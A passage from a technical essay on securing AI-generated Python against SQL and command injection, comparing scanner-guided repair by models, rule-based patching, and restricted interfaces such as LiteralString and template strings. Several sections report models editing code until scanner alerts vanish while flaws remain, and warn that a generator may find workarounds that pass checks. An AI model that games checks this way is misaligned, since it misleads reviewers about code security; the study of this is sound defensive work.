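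Most of the weakness types in the three benchmarks are also unrelated to injection. RiskyPy comes closest to focusing on injection, since command injection, SQL injection, improper input validation and the unsafe loading of stored objects account for 61% of the checkers' findings there. A wrapper that checked only for injection would not have raised the alert about the server's address.

### What happened when the model saw the alerts

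Lunghi and colleagues also tested whether a model writes better code if it receives the alerts as it writes. In their Steering method, a program runs Semgrep each time the model completes a line. If Semgrep raises an alert, the program deletes that line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore any recommendation that conflicts with the task. If the same alert comes back, the model starts again from the beginning. A variant called Comment writes the alert into the code as a comment.

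The shares of programs that were both functional and secure changed as follows under Steering:

| Generator | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench | RiskyPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 31.4% → 34.8% | 38.9% → 28.6% | 52.5% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.3% → 6.4% | 4.8% → 3.6% | 31.5% → 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.9% → 14.0% | 10.3% → 10.3% | 34.7% → 30.6% |

Only DeepSeek's gain on RiskyPy and its loss on BaxBench were statistically significant. Steering achieved the gain with only 1.7 times as many output tokens as writing the code once. FDSP, which has the model turn a finished Bandit report into several candidate repairs, reached 66.2% but used 9.8 times as many tokens as writing the code once. Asking DeepSeek to criticise and revise its own code without a checker reached 63.5%, with 18.3 times as many. Much of the improvement is therefore available without static analysis, but it takes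 more tokens.

Even in the successful case, the share of DeepSeek's RiskyPy programs that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%, while the share that the judge considered secure rose from 54.3% to 77.6%.

On BaxBench, Semgrep's alerts led models to break working programs. The specification requires the server to listen on the address `0.0.0.0` so that programs outside its container can reach it, but Semgrep has a rule against using that address. In 79 of the 83 cases where the alert appeared and the original program worked, the models removed the required address, despite the instruction to put the task first. The servers still started, but nothing outside the container could reach them. Fewer attacks succeeded against these applications because attackers could not reach them either. The most extreme case was FDSP with DeepSeek, where no attack succeeded but only 2.4% of the applications still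 worked.

Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules ever interrupted the models, and none of them concerned SQL. Two of the common ones concern injection. The rule against `shell=True` came up 111 times across the three models. Steering produced a working, secure program in 5 of those cases, broke a working program in 13, and made no important difference in most of the others. The rule against `eval` came up 33 times for DeepSeek, which fixed 21 programs and broke none. The two Qwen models fixed 2 of 82 programs and broke 29.

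These counts somewhat overstate the harm, because a program counts as fixed only if it has no other flaw, and one faulty edit counts against every rule that fired. DeepSeek still clearly did better than the Qwen models. Replacing `eval` or a shell string requires reorganising the code around it, and the Qwen models often removed the dangerous call without writing a working replacement. The larger Qwen model did no better than the smaller one, so size alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's success.

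### Judging a repair by the scanner that prompted it

Rescanning repaired code with the scanner that guided the repairs can't show how many flaws it missed. In Firouzi and Ghafari's figures, 39% of the programs are flawed and Semgrep finds 54% of those. Even if the generator repaired every reported flaw and introduced no new ones, about 18% of the programs (0.39 × 0.46) would still be flawed, and Semgrep would pass them all.

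Lunghi and colleagues measured how much scanners overstate security gains by scoring the same programs with the scanners and with an independent judge. They compared four scanner-based methods, on three generators, against unguided code from RiskyPy. The share of programs that worked and raised no scanner alert rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share that worked and were secure according to the judge rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek. For the larger Qwen model under Steering, the scanners' measure rose from 19.2% to 44.3% while the judge's fell from 34.7% to 30.6%.

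False alarms account for part of the difference. Between 39% and 52% of the working RiskyPy programs that the scanners flagged were already secure. Rewriting such a program until the alert disappears improves the scanner's score without making the program more secure. Another part comes from programs that still have a flaw after the alert disappears, which happened in 9% to 12% of the cases where an alert had interrupted the model.

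A second scanner is a weak check on the first. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues had two small models repair their code whenever Bandit reported a problem. The share of programs without a Bandit alert rose from 10% to 53% for one model and from 5% to 59% for the other, and Semgrep's results seemed to confirm the improvement. But Bandit and Semgrep have similar rules for the most common patterns, including `eval` and `shell=True`, so removing one of these patterns clears the alert in both. The repairs also broke about half of the programs that had worked.

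Scanners with less in common can produce opposite results on the same revision. When Cocenzo and Bento had Claude criticise and improve its Python code, the share of snippets that Semgrep flagged fell from 83% to 46%. CodeQL's findings in the same code nearly tripled, mostly because of reports about input validation. The revised code may contain new flaws, or CodeQL may report more because the code is longer. It is impossible to tell which without human labels or attacks.

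## Should the repair be made by rules or by the model?

When a wrapper finds an injection flaw, it can repair the code with a fixed rule or send the code and the alert to a model, often the one that generated it. Lunghi and colleagues found that alerts led some models to write safer code and others to break working programs. A fixed rule seldom breaks a program, but it often doesn't cover the code that needs repair.

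### Patching by fixed patterns

Altiero and colleagues took the first approach with PatchitPy, an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor that repairs AI-generated Python by fixed patterns. It comes from the same group in Naples as DeVAIC, the detector for incomplete code. According to its documentation, a developer selects a program or part of one and starts the analysis. The extension then lists the types of vulnerability it found, with a comment on the remedy for each, and the developer clicks Yes to apply the fix or No to leave the code alone.

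This suits the snippets that an assistant shows in a chat window. But a repair may depend on facts outside the selected code, such as whether a caller has already doubled the apostrophes in `name`. With PatchitPy, the developer can consider that before clicking Yes. A wrapper usually runs without a developer to approve each repair, so its rules must check such conditions in the program and leave the code unchanged if they can't.

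Rule-based repair often leaves code unchanged, as when Codemodder and TAPS meet queries built in ways they can't follow. The flaw then remains, but so does the alert, so the wrapper can reject the program.

Rules are also fast. A detector like that of Cotroneo and colleagues takes a fraction of a second for a typical snippet, and changing a few lines adds little to that. A wrong rule causes the same error in every program with the same pattern, as with the misplaced colon in the Hibernate example, but a test is likely to expose the mistake quickly, and one correction removes it everywhere.

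### Returning the alert to the model

Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Static Analysis for Feedback-Driven Security Patching in LLM-Generated Code*, tested repair by the model with a method called FDSP. Bandit scans a generated Python program, and the model reads the report and proposes three different remedies, such as a parameterised query or an input check. The model then applies each remedy in up to three rounds, stopping as soon as Bandit reports no problems.

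They collected 470 tasks from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow and compared FDSP with simpler methods. The table gives the share of GPT-4's programs that each scanner flagged afterwards:

| Treatment | Bandit | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 17.9% |
| Model asked to find and fix any security issue | 25.1% | 9.6% |
| Model criticises its own code, then revises it | 24.8% | 8.7% |
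| Model revises the code using Bandit's report | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| FDSP | 7.4% | 7.7% |

Bandit's report made a large difference when Bandit also checked the repaired programs. When they were checked with CodeQL, which wasn't used in the repairs, GPT-4 did about as well without the report, and FDSP beat self-criticism by five programs out of 470. On two smaller benchmarks, CodeQL flagged three more programs after FDSP than after the plain request to find and fix security issues. Semgrep's results favour FDSP, but its rules overlap with Bandit's. CodeQL misses many flaws, so its results aren't conclusive, but Bandit's results must overstate the success of a method that stops when Bandit finds no more flaws.

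Other checks were more encouraging. Alrashedy and colleagues read 30 repaired programs and found that over 90% contained a genuine remedy, such as a parameterised query. Of the 189 programs that FDSP had revised, 182 passed unit tests. But when Lunghi and colleagues tested whole web backends, FDSP broke nearly all of DeepSeek's applications. The results probably differ partly because Alrashedy's team tested single functions and replaced databases and operating-system calls with stand-ins. A stand-in database typically accepts any query text, so it wouldn't reveal a wrong placeholder form or a column name bound as a value.

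Command injection and SQL injection were the flaws that the models most often failed to remove. In two of the three published SQL examples that GPT-4 couldn't repair, it noted in its proposed remedy that SQLite has no placeholders for table names. A parameterising rule faces the same obstacle, which GPT-4 described correctly but didn't find a way round.

*Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Ca' Foscari University of Venice, separated finding flaws from fixing them. Four older open models wrote C programs for 100 small tasks. The researchers kept the 89 tasks for which every model's program compiled, giving 356 programs. Infer, Meta's static analyser, reported 44 vulnerabilities in these programs, five of which were false alarms. The researchers then asked each model whether particular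 types of vulnerability were present. After merging repeated flaws in the same file, there were 25 real cases to find. Llama 3 8B almost always answered no and found one. Gemma 7B found 23, but mostly by answering yes to everything, so at most 4% of its yes answers were right, whichever model had written the code.

The same models did much better once they had Infer's description of a flaw and its line number. With up to six attempts per program, they removed 77% of the alerts. Llama 3 8B, which had found almost nothing by itself, removed 66%, and the two best models removed 89%.

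The true success rate may have been higher still. The researchers inspected the 39 alerts that remained and judged 38 of them false. Only five of the original 44 alerts were false, so across the four models at most 20 of the remaining alerts could have been false from the start. If the inspectors judged consistently, at least 18 had been genuine before the repair, and the models had fixed those flaws in a form that Infer still flagged. A wrapper that relied on Infer would have rejected these repairs. The flaws were memory errors, such as the use of a missing pointer, so the percentages don't carry over to injection. But the gap between finding and fixing flaws supports using an analyser to locate the flaw and a model to edit the code.

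More recent models also benefit from alerts. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov ran four Claude models on 26 Python tasks, ten times in each set-up. When a second model reviewed the code and the generator revised it, CodeQL and Bandit findings fell by 42%. When the generator also saw the scanners' findings, findings fell by 57%, though here again the scanners that guided the repairs were also used to measure them. Between 15% and 22% of the revisions introduced a type of finding that wasn't there before. Opus 4.8 wrote the cleanest first drafts, but Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest findings after repair.

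Repeated runs also gave different results. Even with the scanners' findings in the prompt, only about 9 of the 26 tasks ended with the same verdict in all ten runs. Some of that variation comes from the first drafts, because the models wrote a new one each time. A rule would produce the same code every time it was applied to the same draft.

### Patches for harder flaws

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) evaluates 6,080 patches by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Of these, 26.0% removed the vulnerability without changing the program's other behaviour. Another 20.1% removed it but changed something else, for instance by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. The 46% success rate given in 2026 press reports combines the first two groups.

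The company's researchers chose six newly disclosed vulnerabilities, including one in the Linux kernel and one in Chrome, whose fixes required changes in several places. When the prompts gave correct information about the cause and the fix, 31% of the patches were clean, compared with 15% when the information was wrong. The rates would probably be much higher for a query concatenated in a new handler. They are more relevant to an injection flaw that spans several files of an old application.

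One of the six vulnerabilities closely resembles SQL injection. In Spring AI, a Java library, user input could reach an evaluator that runs expressions as code. Both models often escaped selected characters in the input instead of using a restricted evaluator, which is the proper fix. Escaping may stop the attack described in the prompt, but the evaluator can still run code if another input gets through. Many programmers have made the same choice with SQL, escaping input rather than using a safer interface.

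1Password classed more than a third of the working patches as fragile for reasons of this kind. In eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, 1Password's Keith Hoodlet says that only about 17% of the clean patches addressed the root cause. That doesn't fit the company's own account. However, 26% of all patches were clean, and if a third of those are fragile, about 17% of all patches remain, so Hoodlet or the outlet may have reported a share of all patches as a share of the clean ones.

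An attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At the combined success rate, each clean patch cost roughly $8 to $11, excluding the cost of identifying which patches were clean. Anthropic responded that generating patches has become easier than verifying them, and recommended running the patched code instead of only inspecting it, with experts as final reviewers. 1Password accepts that its cost limits and default settings may have reduced the models' performance.

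A model may also introduce an injection flaw while repairing something else. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches* (2025) examines patches for ordinary bugs in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. Manual inspection confirmed 44 new vulnerabilities in the patches of one agent, OpenHands, including ten command injections and eight injections through `eval`. Another agent, SWE-agent, introduced only four vulnerabilities. A wrapper therefore has to analyse a patched program again for every type of injection it covers, not only the type it reported.

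### How Copilot Autofix judges a suggestion

GitHub's Copilot Autofix, a widely available tool, uses a model to suggest a repair based on the description and location of a CodeQL alert. In the spring of 2026, GitHub used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for this. The criteria for success differ between parts of the product.

The basic version of Copilot Autofix makes one suggestion per alert. A developer reviews it, decides whether to use it, and applies it by hand. Microsoft, GitHub's owner, warns that a suggestion may be incorrect, incomplete or insecure, and tells developers to test it before merging.

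GitHub monitors the overall quality of suggestions using more than 2,300 alerts from public projects where existing tests cover the flagged code. The best suggestions clear the alert, keep the tests passing and need no editing. In its launch announcement, *Found means fixed* (2024), GitHub said the product could fix more than two thirds of the vulnerabilities found, with little or no editing. That figure describes how much work developers save and doesn't show whether an attack would still succeed.

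A newer version gives the alert to an agent, which edits the code and then runs CodeQL again. GitHub notes that this run uses the default set of queries, so it can't confirm a fix for an alert that came from the extended set or from a company's own queries. Even for default queries, the run only confirms that the alert is gone. Cao and colleagues showed that the flaw may still be there.

Existing tests don't close this gap, because few test suites include attack inputs such as `' OR 1=1 --` in a customer's name field. Human developers have also written incomplete fixes. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) describes a flaw in PyYAML, a Python library for reading data files, that let attackers run code. The project released a fix in 2020, but it was incomplete and a second was needed. To confirm a repair, a wrapper should replay an attack that worked on the old program, along with variations of that attack.

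### What each method is good for

The best argument for rules is that people can verify them in advance. A team can work out when binding a value is right, write a rule that checks for those conditions, and test it on hundreds of programs before it changes any real code. Misleading comments also don't affect a rule, whereas a model reads comments along with the code, so one claiming that a caller has already checked `sort` may lead it to leave the flaw in place.

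The best argument for using a model is that many repairs need information no fixed rule can extract. For example, the user's original request may list the columns that customers can sort by, and a model can read that request. A model can also reorganise code around a dangerous call, as DeepSeek did with `eval` in the experiment by Lunghi and colleagues. Programmers can also assemble a query in more ways than anybody will write rules for.

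Even a wrapper without model repair relies on a model to fix the code if it rejects a program and returns it to the generator with the offending path, because the generator is itself a model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 programs contain one flaw each and the checker reports 240 of them. Rules can repair half of the reported flaws, always correctly. A model correctly repairs 90% of that easier half and 60% of the other half. In a further 10% of each half, the model's edit clears the alert but leaves the flaw, a rate close to what Lunghi's team measured. The wrapper rejects any program that still raises an alert.

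| Repair by | Correctly repaired | Rejected | Still flawed but accepted after repair | Flawed programs accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 120 | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| Model only | 180 | 36 | 24 | 84 |
| Rules first, then the model | 192 | 36 | 12 | 72 |

The last column includes the 60 flaws that the checker never reported. Rules alone let the fewest flaws through but reject the most programs. Adding the model repairs 72 of the 120 rejected programs but results in 12 hidden flaws. Using rules first halves the number of hidden flaws compared with the model alone, since the model edits half as many programs, but it adds only 12 correct repairs. The main benefit of the rules is therefore fewer unreliable edits. The example also shows why published repair rates for models can mislead, since they include easy cases that a rule could have handled, whereas a mixed design depends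 on how well the model repairs the harder cases that remain.

### Rules first, then the model

In the mixed design, the wrapper first applies each rule whose conditions it can verify. A rule binds `name` in the original shop handler because the wrapper can verify that the value fills one string literal, that the program doesn't change it before the query runs, and that the project's settings identify the database module. No rule can choose the permitted sort columns, so the wrapper passes that choice to the model.

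The information given to the model affects the repair, as the difference between 31% and 15% in the 1Password experiment suggests. *Not Just Any Example* (2026) likewise reports that showing models random examples of earlier fixes lowered the repair rate for three models. The system described in *VulKey* (2026) first matches a flaw to a repair pattern written from expert knowledge. Each pattern combines the type of weakness, an edit such as inserting a variable, and the security mechanism involved. A model then uses the pattern to write the patch. The system outperformed earlier ones on every benchmark its developers used. Because the model still writes the patch, the pattern makes a correct repair more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

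For `sort`, the wrapper can give the model the path from `request.args` to `execute`, the column names in the schema, and an instruction to choose the column from constants in the program. This instruction specifies a form of repair that the analyser can verify, so the wrapper will reject fewer correct repairs. A plain taint analysis would reject an equally safe repair that checks `sort` against a list and then uses the original string.

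After the edit, the wrapper analyses the whole program again and compares the old and new versions on ordinary requests. Neither check is enough by itself:

| The model's edit | Fresh taint analysis | Comparison on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Uses `sort` to look up one of two permitted columns | passes | passes |
| Deletes apostrophes and semicolons from `sort` | reports the flaw | passes |
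| Removes the `ORDER BY` clause | passes | fails if the test rows are out of order |
| Binds `sort` to a placeholder | passes | fails if the test rows are out of order |
| Also permits sorting by `profit` | passes | passes |

The second edit is dangerous because a column name isn't inside quotes, so an attacker needs neither character. The analysis catches it only if the library model for `replace` passes taint on. No automatic check catches the last edit, so a person should approve the list of columns.

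The wrapper must also keep the model away from anything that determines whether a repair passes, including the tests, the lists of sources and sinks, and comments that tell a scanner to skip a line. It should limit the number of attempts, because each one is another chance to produce a version that passes only because of a gap in the analysis. Dolcetti and colleagues stopped after six because further rounds brought little improvement.

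### What remains of the guarantee

A sound analyser's result applies to the program it analysed, whoever wrote it. Once a model edits the code, the earlier result no longer applies, even to functions the model didn't change, because they may call one that it did. If the wrapper reanalyses the whole program and it passes, the security guarantee is as strong as it would be after a rule-based edit, under the same conditions. The hidden flaws in the numerical example arise because its checker isn't sound.

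The guarantee of faithful behaviour doesn't survive. For a rule, people can prove once that the new query has the same effect as the old one for every ordinary input, as long as the rule's conditions hold. For a model's edit, the wrapper has only the requests it tried. It should therefore record who made each change, perhaps by adding two lines to its message for `orders.py`:

```
name: bound by rule; behaviour preserved under the rule's conditions
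sort: rewritten by model; same results on 40 test requests
```

When the model makes the repair, the process is only partly repeatable. The wrapper always produces the same result for the same repaired program, but asking the model again may produce a different repair. Storing the accepted version avoids this until somebody changes the code.

The conditions of the security guarantee also need more attention after a model's edit. One of them is that the program doesn't rebuild the user's text character by character. A placeholder rule never inserts code that does this, but a model trying to clean an input might write:

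```python
safe = {c: c for c in string.printable}
sort = "".join(safe.get(c, "") for c in request.args["sort"])
```

`string.printable` contains every ordinary ASCII character, including those needed for an attack, so this apparent filter returns an attack string unchanged. To accept the correct repair of `sort`, an analyser must treat a dictionary lookup as a choice between constants, but it would then mark this result as clean too. The wrapper can prevent this by treating a lookup as safe only if the key is the complete request value and every entry in the dictionary is a permitted column name.

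## Would stricter programming interfaces make the wrapper dependable?

A wrapper that searches arbitrary code for unsafe data flows has to account for every way a program can build a string. It can avoid most of this work by restricting what the generated code may call. The program may query the database only through functions that can't take untrusted text as part of a query's structure, and the wrapper rejects any program that reaches the database another way.

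In *Secure by Design at Google*, Kern (2024) states the goal as an invariant that covers every query call, every reachable program state and every request. The query text must consist only of trustworthy pieces, and all other data must arrive as bound values. In *Safe Coding*, Kern (2025) explains that this is hard to check with ordinary query functions because a string carries no record of where it came from. A function that pastes its argument into a query is therefore as risky as the database call itself, and so is any function that passes its own argument to such a function. If the query function accepts only a special type, each call can be checked on its own.

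### Strings made only of literals

Python 3.11 introduced such a type, `LiteralString`, which Srinivasan and Bleaney proposed in *PEP 675*. It covers strings that a program builds entirely from text in its own source code. A type checker, which compares the types of values with the declared ones without running the program, enforces it:

```python
def order_query(column: LiteralString) -> LiteralString:
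    return "SELECT id FROM orders ORDER BY " + column

order_query("price")                # accepted
order_query(request.args["sort"])   # error: expected LiteralString, got str
```

Two literal strings joined with `+` give a `LiteralString`, and a literal joined with an ordinary `str` gives a `str`. This is the taint rule for `+`, with `LiteralString` in place of U and `str` in place of T. But a taint analyser treats a value as clean unless it can trace the value to a listed source, whereas the type checker treats a string as `str` unless it can trace the string to literals. Web fields, files and database reads all give a `str`, so nobody has to list the sources, and a malicious name stored by an earlier request can't pass as a `LiteralString`.

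The type also handles a function parameter whose callers aren't visible. `order_query` has to declare `column` as a `LiteralString` or its own body fails the check, and the checker then examines each caller separately. A query built across several branches still passes if every piece is a literal. Some type checkers also accept a value after an equality test, so inside `if sort == "price":` they treat `sort` as the literal `price`. A plain taint analysis would raise a false alarm there.

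Srinivasan and Bleaney looked at open-source projects that use Python's SQLite module. About 67% of the calls to `execute` contained a string literal, and the other 33% passed a local variable that might be unsafe. Requiring a literal inside the call would reject all of the latter, while `LiteralString` rejects only the variables that contain non-literal text. They add that type checkers usually take seconds, while taint analysers take minutes.

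Python doesn't enforce type annotations at runtime, when the query is an ordinary string, so code can bypass the check in several ways. A programmer can use `cast` to declare any string a `LiteralString`, or silence the error with a `# type: ignore` comment. A value of type `Any`, which typically comes from unannotated code, also passes. There is no equivalent type for byte strings, so if a query function also accepts bytes, the check doesn't cover them.

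The type checker also depends on the accuracy of the stubs, the files that describe the types of code it can't inspect. *PEP 675* lists the string method `lower` as returning a `LiteralString` for any string, which is evidently a slip. If a stub contained that line, `request.args["sort"].lower()` would count as trusted text.

Some type checkers may not enforce the type. A participant in the *PEP 675* discussion thread reported that pyright and Pyre supported it but mypy and pytype did not yet. Support may have changed since, so a wrapper should first run its type checker on a program with a known violation and stop if the program passes.

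### Template strings

Python 3.14 added a mechanism that still works while the program runs. In an f-string such as `f"Hello {name}"`, Python inserts the value immediately and returns a finished string. The template strings, or t-strings, of *PEP 750* (Baker, van Rossum and colleagues, 2024) look the same apart from the first letter, but return an object of type `Template`. For the customer search, it holds the fixed text and the value separately:

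```python
q = t"SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = {name} ORDER BY placed_on"

q.strings   # ("SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = ", " ORDER BY placed_on")
q.values    # (name's value,)
```

A database library can put a placeholder between the two pieces of text and bind the value. The city search, which needed twin strings and nested lists in the 2009 rewriting method, becomes short because each template carries its own values:

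```python
where = t" WHERE customer = {name}"
if "city" in request.args:
    where = where + t" AND city = {request.args['city']}"
query = t"SELECT id FROM orders" + where
```

Python doesn't let programmers join a `Template` to an ordinary string. In a discussion of *PEP 750*, a participant who appears to speak for Psycopg, a PostgreSQL driver, had warned that people would otherwise write `t"SELECT " + field + t" FROM table"` and make injection possible again. Baker and colleagues give a different reason for the ban: it would be unclear whether the string was meant as fixed text or as a value. A programmer can still write `Template(field)`, which turns the content of any variable into fixed text, so a wrapper has to forbid that call.

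Psycopg has accepted t-strings directly since version 3.3, which Varrazzo announced in *Psycopg 3.3 released* (2025). In SQLAlchemy, a widely used database library, the `tstring` function turns a template's values into bound parameters and raises an error if it receives a plain string. For other drivers, small libraries such as t-sql convert a template into a parameterised query. On Django's forum, *Supporting t-strings from Python 3.14* proposes that the web framework accept templates in its raw SQL functions.

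In a discussion about template strings and parameter bindings for the SQLite driver APSW, one commenter called templates a really bad match for SQL, because merging values into the query text and parsing them out again wastes work and keeps the driver from reusing cached statements. This objection applies only to libraries that merge the values, since a library that produces placeholders sends the same query text every time.

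### The shop handler behind a restricted interface

Accepting t-strings isn't enough if the driver also accepts strings. Psycopg's *Static Typing* says that `execute` should receive only literal strings, but that again depends on a type checker. The wrapper can instead supply a small module that is the only code allowed to touch the driver:

```python
# db.py
from string.templatelib import Template

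def fetch_rows(query: Template) -> list:
    if type(query) is not Template:
        raise TypeError("write the query as a t-string")
    with pool.connection() as conn:
        return conn.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The function returns rows and keeps the cursor to itself, because a cursor has an `execute` method that accepts strings. (A real module would also define `pool`, the set of open connections, and a function for statements that return no rows.) The shop handler now looks like this:

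```python
from db import fetch_rows

COLUMNS = {"date": t"placed_on", "price": t"price"}

name = request.args["name"]
sort = COLUMNS.get(request.args.get("sort"), t"placed_on")
rows = fetch_rows(t"SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = {name} ORDER BY {sort:q}")
```

The `q` after the colon tells Psycopg to include `sort` as part of the query. According to Psycopg's *Template string queries*, it accepts only another template or one of the library's own SQL objects there. The user's text merely selects an entry in `COLUMNS`, and an unknown key selects the default. The other ways of writing the same clause behave quite differently if `sort` is still the string from the request:

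| In the `ORDER BY` clause | What happens |
|---|---|
| `{sort}` | Psycopg binds the string, and the rows stay unsorted |
| `{sort:i}` | Psycopg quotes the string as a name, so a user can sort by any column, including `profit` |
| `{sort:q}` | Psycopg rejects the string |

The `i` form is also risky where a value belongs. If a generator writes `customer = {name:i}`, a user can enter `customer` as the name. The database then compares the column with itself and returns every order that has a customer. This attack needs no special characters because the input is treated as a column name. *PEP 750* also lets a program compute the letter after the colon at run time. The simplest rule is to forbid everything after the colon except a plain `q`.

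pgjones, in *Show HN*, presents a library called SQL-tString that builds the allowed list into its interface. It raises an error if a template contains a variable where a column name belongs, and the programmer has to declare the valid names before it accepts one. A generator that forgot the list would find out the first time the line ran.

The wrapper can now check each generated file for a few forbidden constructs:

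- importing a database driver, or anything from `db.py` except its query functions
- calling `Template(...)`
- putting quotes around an inserted value, or anything but `q` after its colon
- using `eval`, `exec` or an import whose module name the program computes
- starting a program that can itself talk to the database

Each of these needs a syntax tree and perhaps a list of names, but no data-flow analysis. The check on `fetch_rows` works even in files without annotations because Python performs it at every call. If someone forgets the `t` before a query, they therefore get an error instead of an injection flaw, but only when the line runs. A type checker would catch the mistake before then.

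### Google's query types and the browser's Trusted Types

Google has used this approach for years in languages with stricter type systems. Its query functions accept a type called `TrustedSqlString`, which programs can create only with a builder whose `Append` method takes constants. In Go, the method's parameter has a type private to the library. Go converts a constant to that type automatically, but converting a string variable would require the type's name, which code outside the library can't use. In Java, a small additional checker enforces the same rule during compilation.

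Srinivasan and Bleaney explain that the restriction on the builder matters because, if anyone could wrap a `SafeSQL` type around any string, a hurried programmer could write `SafeSQL(query)` and carry on. Django's `mark_safe`, which declares a string to be safe HTML, can be applied to any string in this way, and at least one published vulnerability shows how it can fail.

Kern reports that the hundreds of applications using Google's safe query interfaces have had no reported SQL injection for more than a decade. Hundreds of web applications built on Google's hardened frameworks have together averaged less than one report of cross-site scripting a year. These are Google's own figures, they count reports rather than flaws, and there is no comparison group. Still, SQL injection is easy to recognise once found, and a decade without a report across so many applications is much stronger evidence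 than any of the scanner results for AI-written code.

The frameworks against cross-site scripting combine templates that escape values automatically with Trusted Types, a browser feature that grew out of Google's internal work. Samuel (2019), in *End-to-end Injection Safety at Scale*, says that this work began more than six years earlier and protects Gmail. Normally a script can assign any string to a page element's `innerHTML`, and the browser parses it as HTML. A website can send a header that makes the browser refuse plain strings there and accept only special objects, which the site's own named policies create after cleaning or checking the text.

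The browser enforces this while the page runs, so a cast in the source code can't bypass it. But a policy that returns its input unchanged would allow every string, so somebody has to review each policy. Trusted Types also covers only scripts that modify a page in the browser. If the server pastes a customer's name into the HTML it sends, the browser can't distinguish the customer's text from the rest of the page.

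Google also moved the check to compile time. According to an abstract on Google Research's page *Christoph Kern*, the company replaced the risky browser functions with safe versions and used a simple checker to make sure developers called only those. The approach had to work for tens of thousands of engineers, and the abstract reports fewer cross-site scripting flaws over a two-year deployment.

SQL needs a different design from web pages. As Srinivasan and Bleaney point out, a Trusted Types policy can usually make text harmless because the result isn't meant to run as code. A query does have to run, and no function can determine from a finished query which parts an attacker wrote, so the SQL types restrict how a program builds the query.

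### What the wrapper could promise

For the rewritten handler, the acceptance message from the sound analyser becomes shorter:

```
orders.py: accepted for SQL injection
No text from outside the source code can enter the structure of a query, provided that:
  - db.py, Psycopg and the database keep bound values separate from the query
  - list 3 names every other way to reach the database from Python
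  - no code assembles a query from single characters or other fragments chosen by the user
Exceptions that a person has approved: 0
```

The conditions about sources, sanitisers, stored data and library models no longer apply. Less remains to check, and it changes less often. People can review the few lines of `db.py` once, and the wrapper can prevent the generator from editing them. The driver can still have flaws like the one in PDO, but an update fixes those for every program at once.

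The ban on other routes is the weakest part in Python. Kern notes that dynamic languages often protect the inside of a module only by naming conventions, and even Java lets a program change another module's private fields through reflection. A handler could reach the connection pool through a chain of attribute lookups that list 3 doesn't cover. A team that needs more certainty could run `db.py` as a separate process and give only that process the database password. The handlers would then have to send it the fixed text and the values separately, and the process would need a list of approved texts, because an object's type is lost when it is sent between processes.

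The last condition concerns what Kern calls laundering, in which a program rebuilds the user's text from literals and so gives it a trusted type. Kern and *PEP 675* both accept this gap because their systems are meant to protect well-meaning developers from mistakes, not to stop malicious ones. In Kern's experience, trusted developers are very unlikely to write such code.

A generator doesn't fit neatly into either group. Its code isn't normally malicious, but if the wrapper keeps returning the code until the check passes, the generator may produce a workaround that no colleague would try. A template-based version of the false filter for `sort` would get past `fetch_rows`, so the wrapper still has to restrict the entries in tables like `COLUMNS`.

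### Rejection and another attempt

Developers resent a tool that rejects working code, but an AI model can try again. Google's error messages point to the safe alternative, and this kind of message also works as a prompt, for example "queries must be t-strings; see `fetch_rows` in `db.py`". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the wrapper rejects 30% of first drafts and each further attempt corrects 60% of those still rejected. After three more attempts, about 2% of the programs would still need a person.

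Retries are less risky here than with a checker that misses flaws, because an ordinary mistake makes the program fail every time, however often the generator repeats it. Retries mostly use up time and tokens, but the application can also lose working features, as in the experiment by Lunghi and colleagues, so the wrapper still has to run the application's tests.

A generator trained on years of older Python will often write `f"... WHERE customer = '{name}'"`. A rule in the rewriter can change the `f` to `t` and remove the apostrophes, which is a smaller edit than moving the variable into an argument list. The rewriter must not do the same to `ORDER BY {sort}`. The wrapper should return that code to the generator and request a table of permitted columns.

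Google's results come from an organisation where experts maintain the libraries and help developers use them. These results don't show how often a current model would produce a working application under the same restrictions. A team can measure this by giving its generator the same tasks with and without the restricted interface, then attacking the running programs as BaxBench does.

Similar bans work for some other injection flaws, but each needs its own interface design. The wrapper can forbid `eval` and `shell=True` and supply a function that starts only listed programs and checks their arguments for leading hyphens. For web pages, it can require auto-escaping templates and allow `mark_safe` only for literals.

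### What it costs

Some legitimate programs don't fit the stricter interfaces. A program that loads its queries from a file gets ordinary strings, even if the file belongs to the project and no user can change it. So does a report builder that lets accountants write their own conditions. Google handles such cases with a central list of exceptions. A module may use the raw database functions only after experts have reviewed all of it, because code anywhere in the module could break the assumptions that make the risky call safe. Kern says a text search before each change is accepted can be enough to enforce the list in a small project.

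A restricted interface works only if exceptions are rare. If every tenth program needed one, people would approve them without much thought, and the interface would protect little. The library therefore has to cover nearly everything ordinary applications do, including optional filters, batch inserts and sorting by permitted columns. At Google, a small team maintains such libraries for thousands of developers. A company with three programmers would have to rely on Psycopg, SQLAlchemy or something similar, and on a recent version of Python.

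Converting existing code would take the most work. When the Python Steering Council accepted *PEP 675*, it expected difficulty in tightening widely used functions that already accept any `str`, because so much code passes them a plain `str`. Kern estimates that the initial effort of converting a codebase ranges from modest, if tools can do most of the work, to very significant. A tool like TAPS could do part of that conversion if it produced templates. The queries it couldn't rewrite would stay on the list of exceptions until somebody rewrote them by hand.

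A new application has no such backlog. If its first commit contains `db.py` and the list of forbidden constructs, the generator has no old queries to copy. An old application can adopt the rule for new files only, which stops the number of risky queries from growing. The wrapper's guarantee would then cover the new files, but the old ones would still need taint analysis, with all its conditions.
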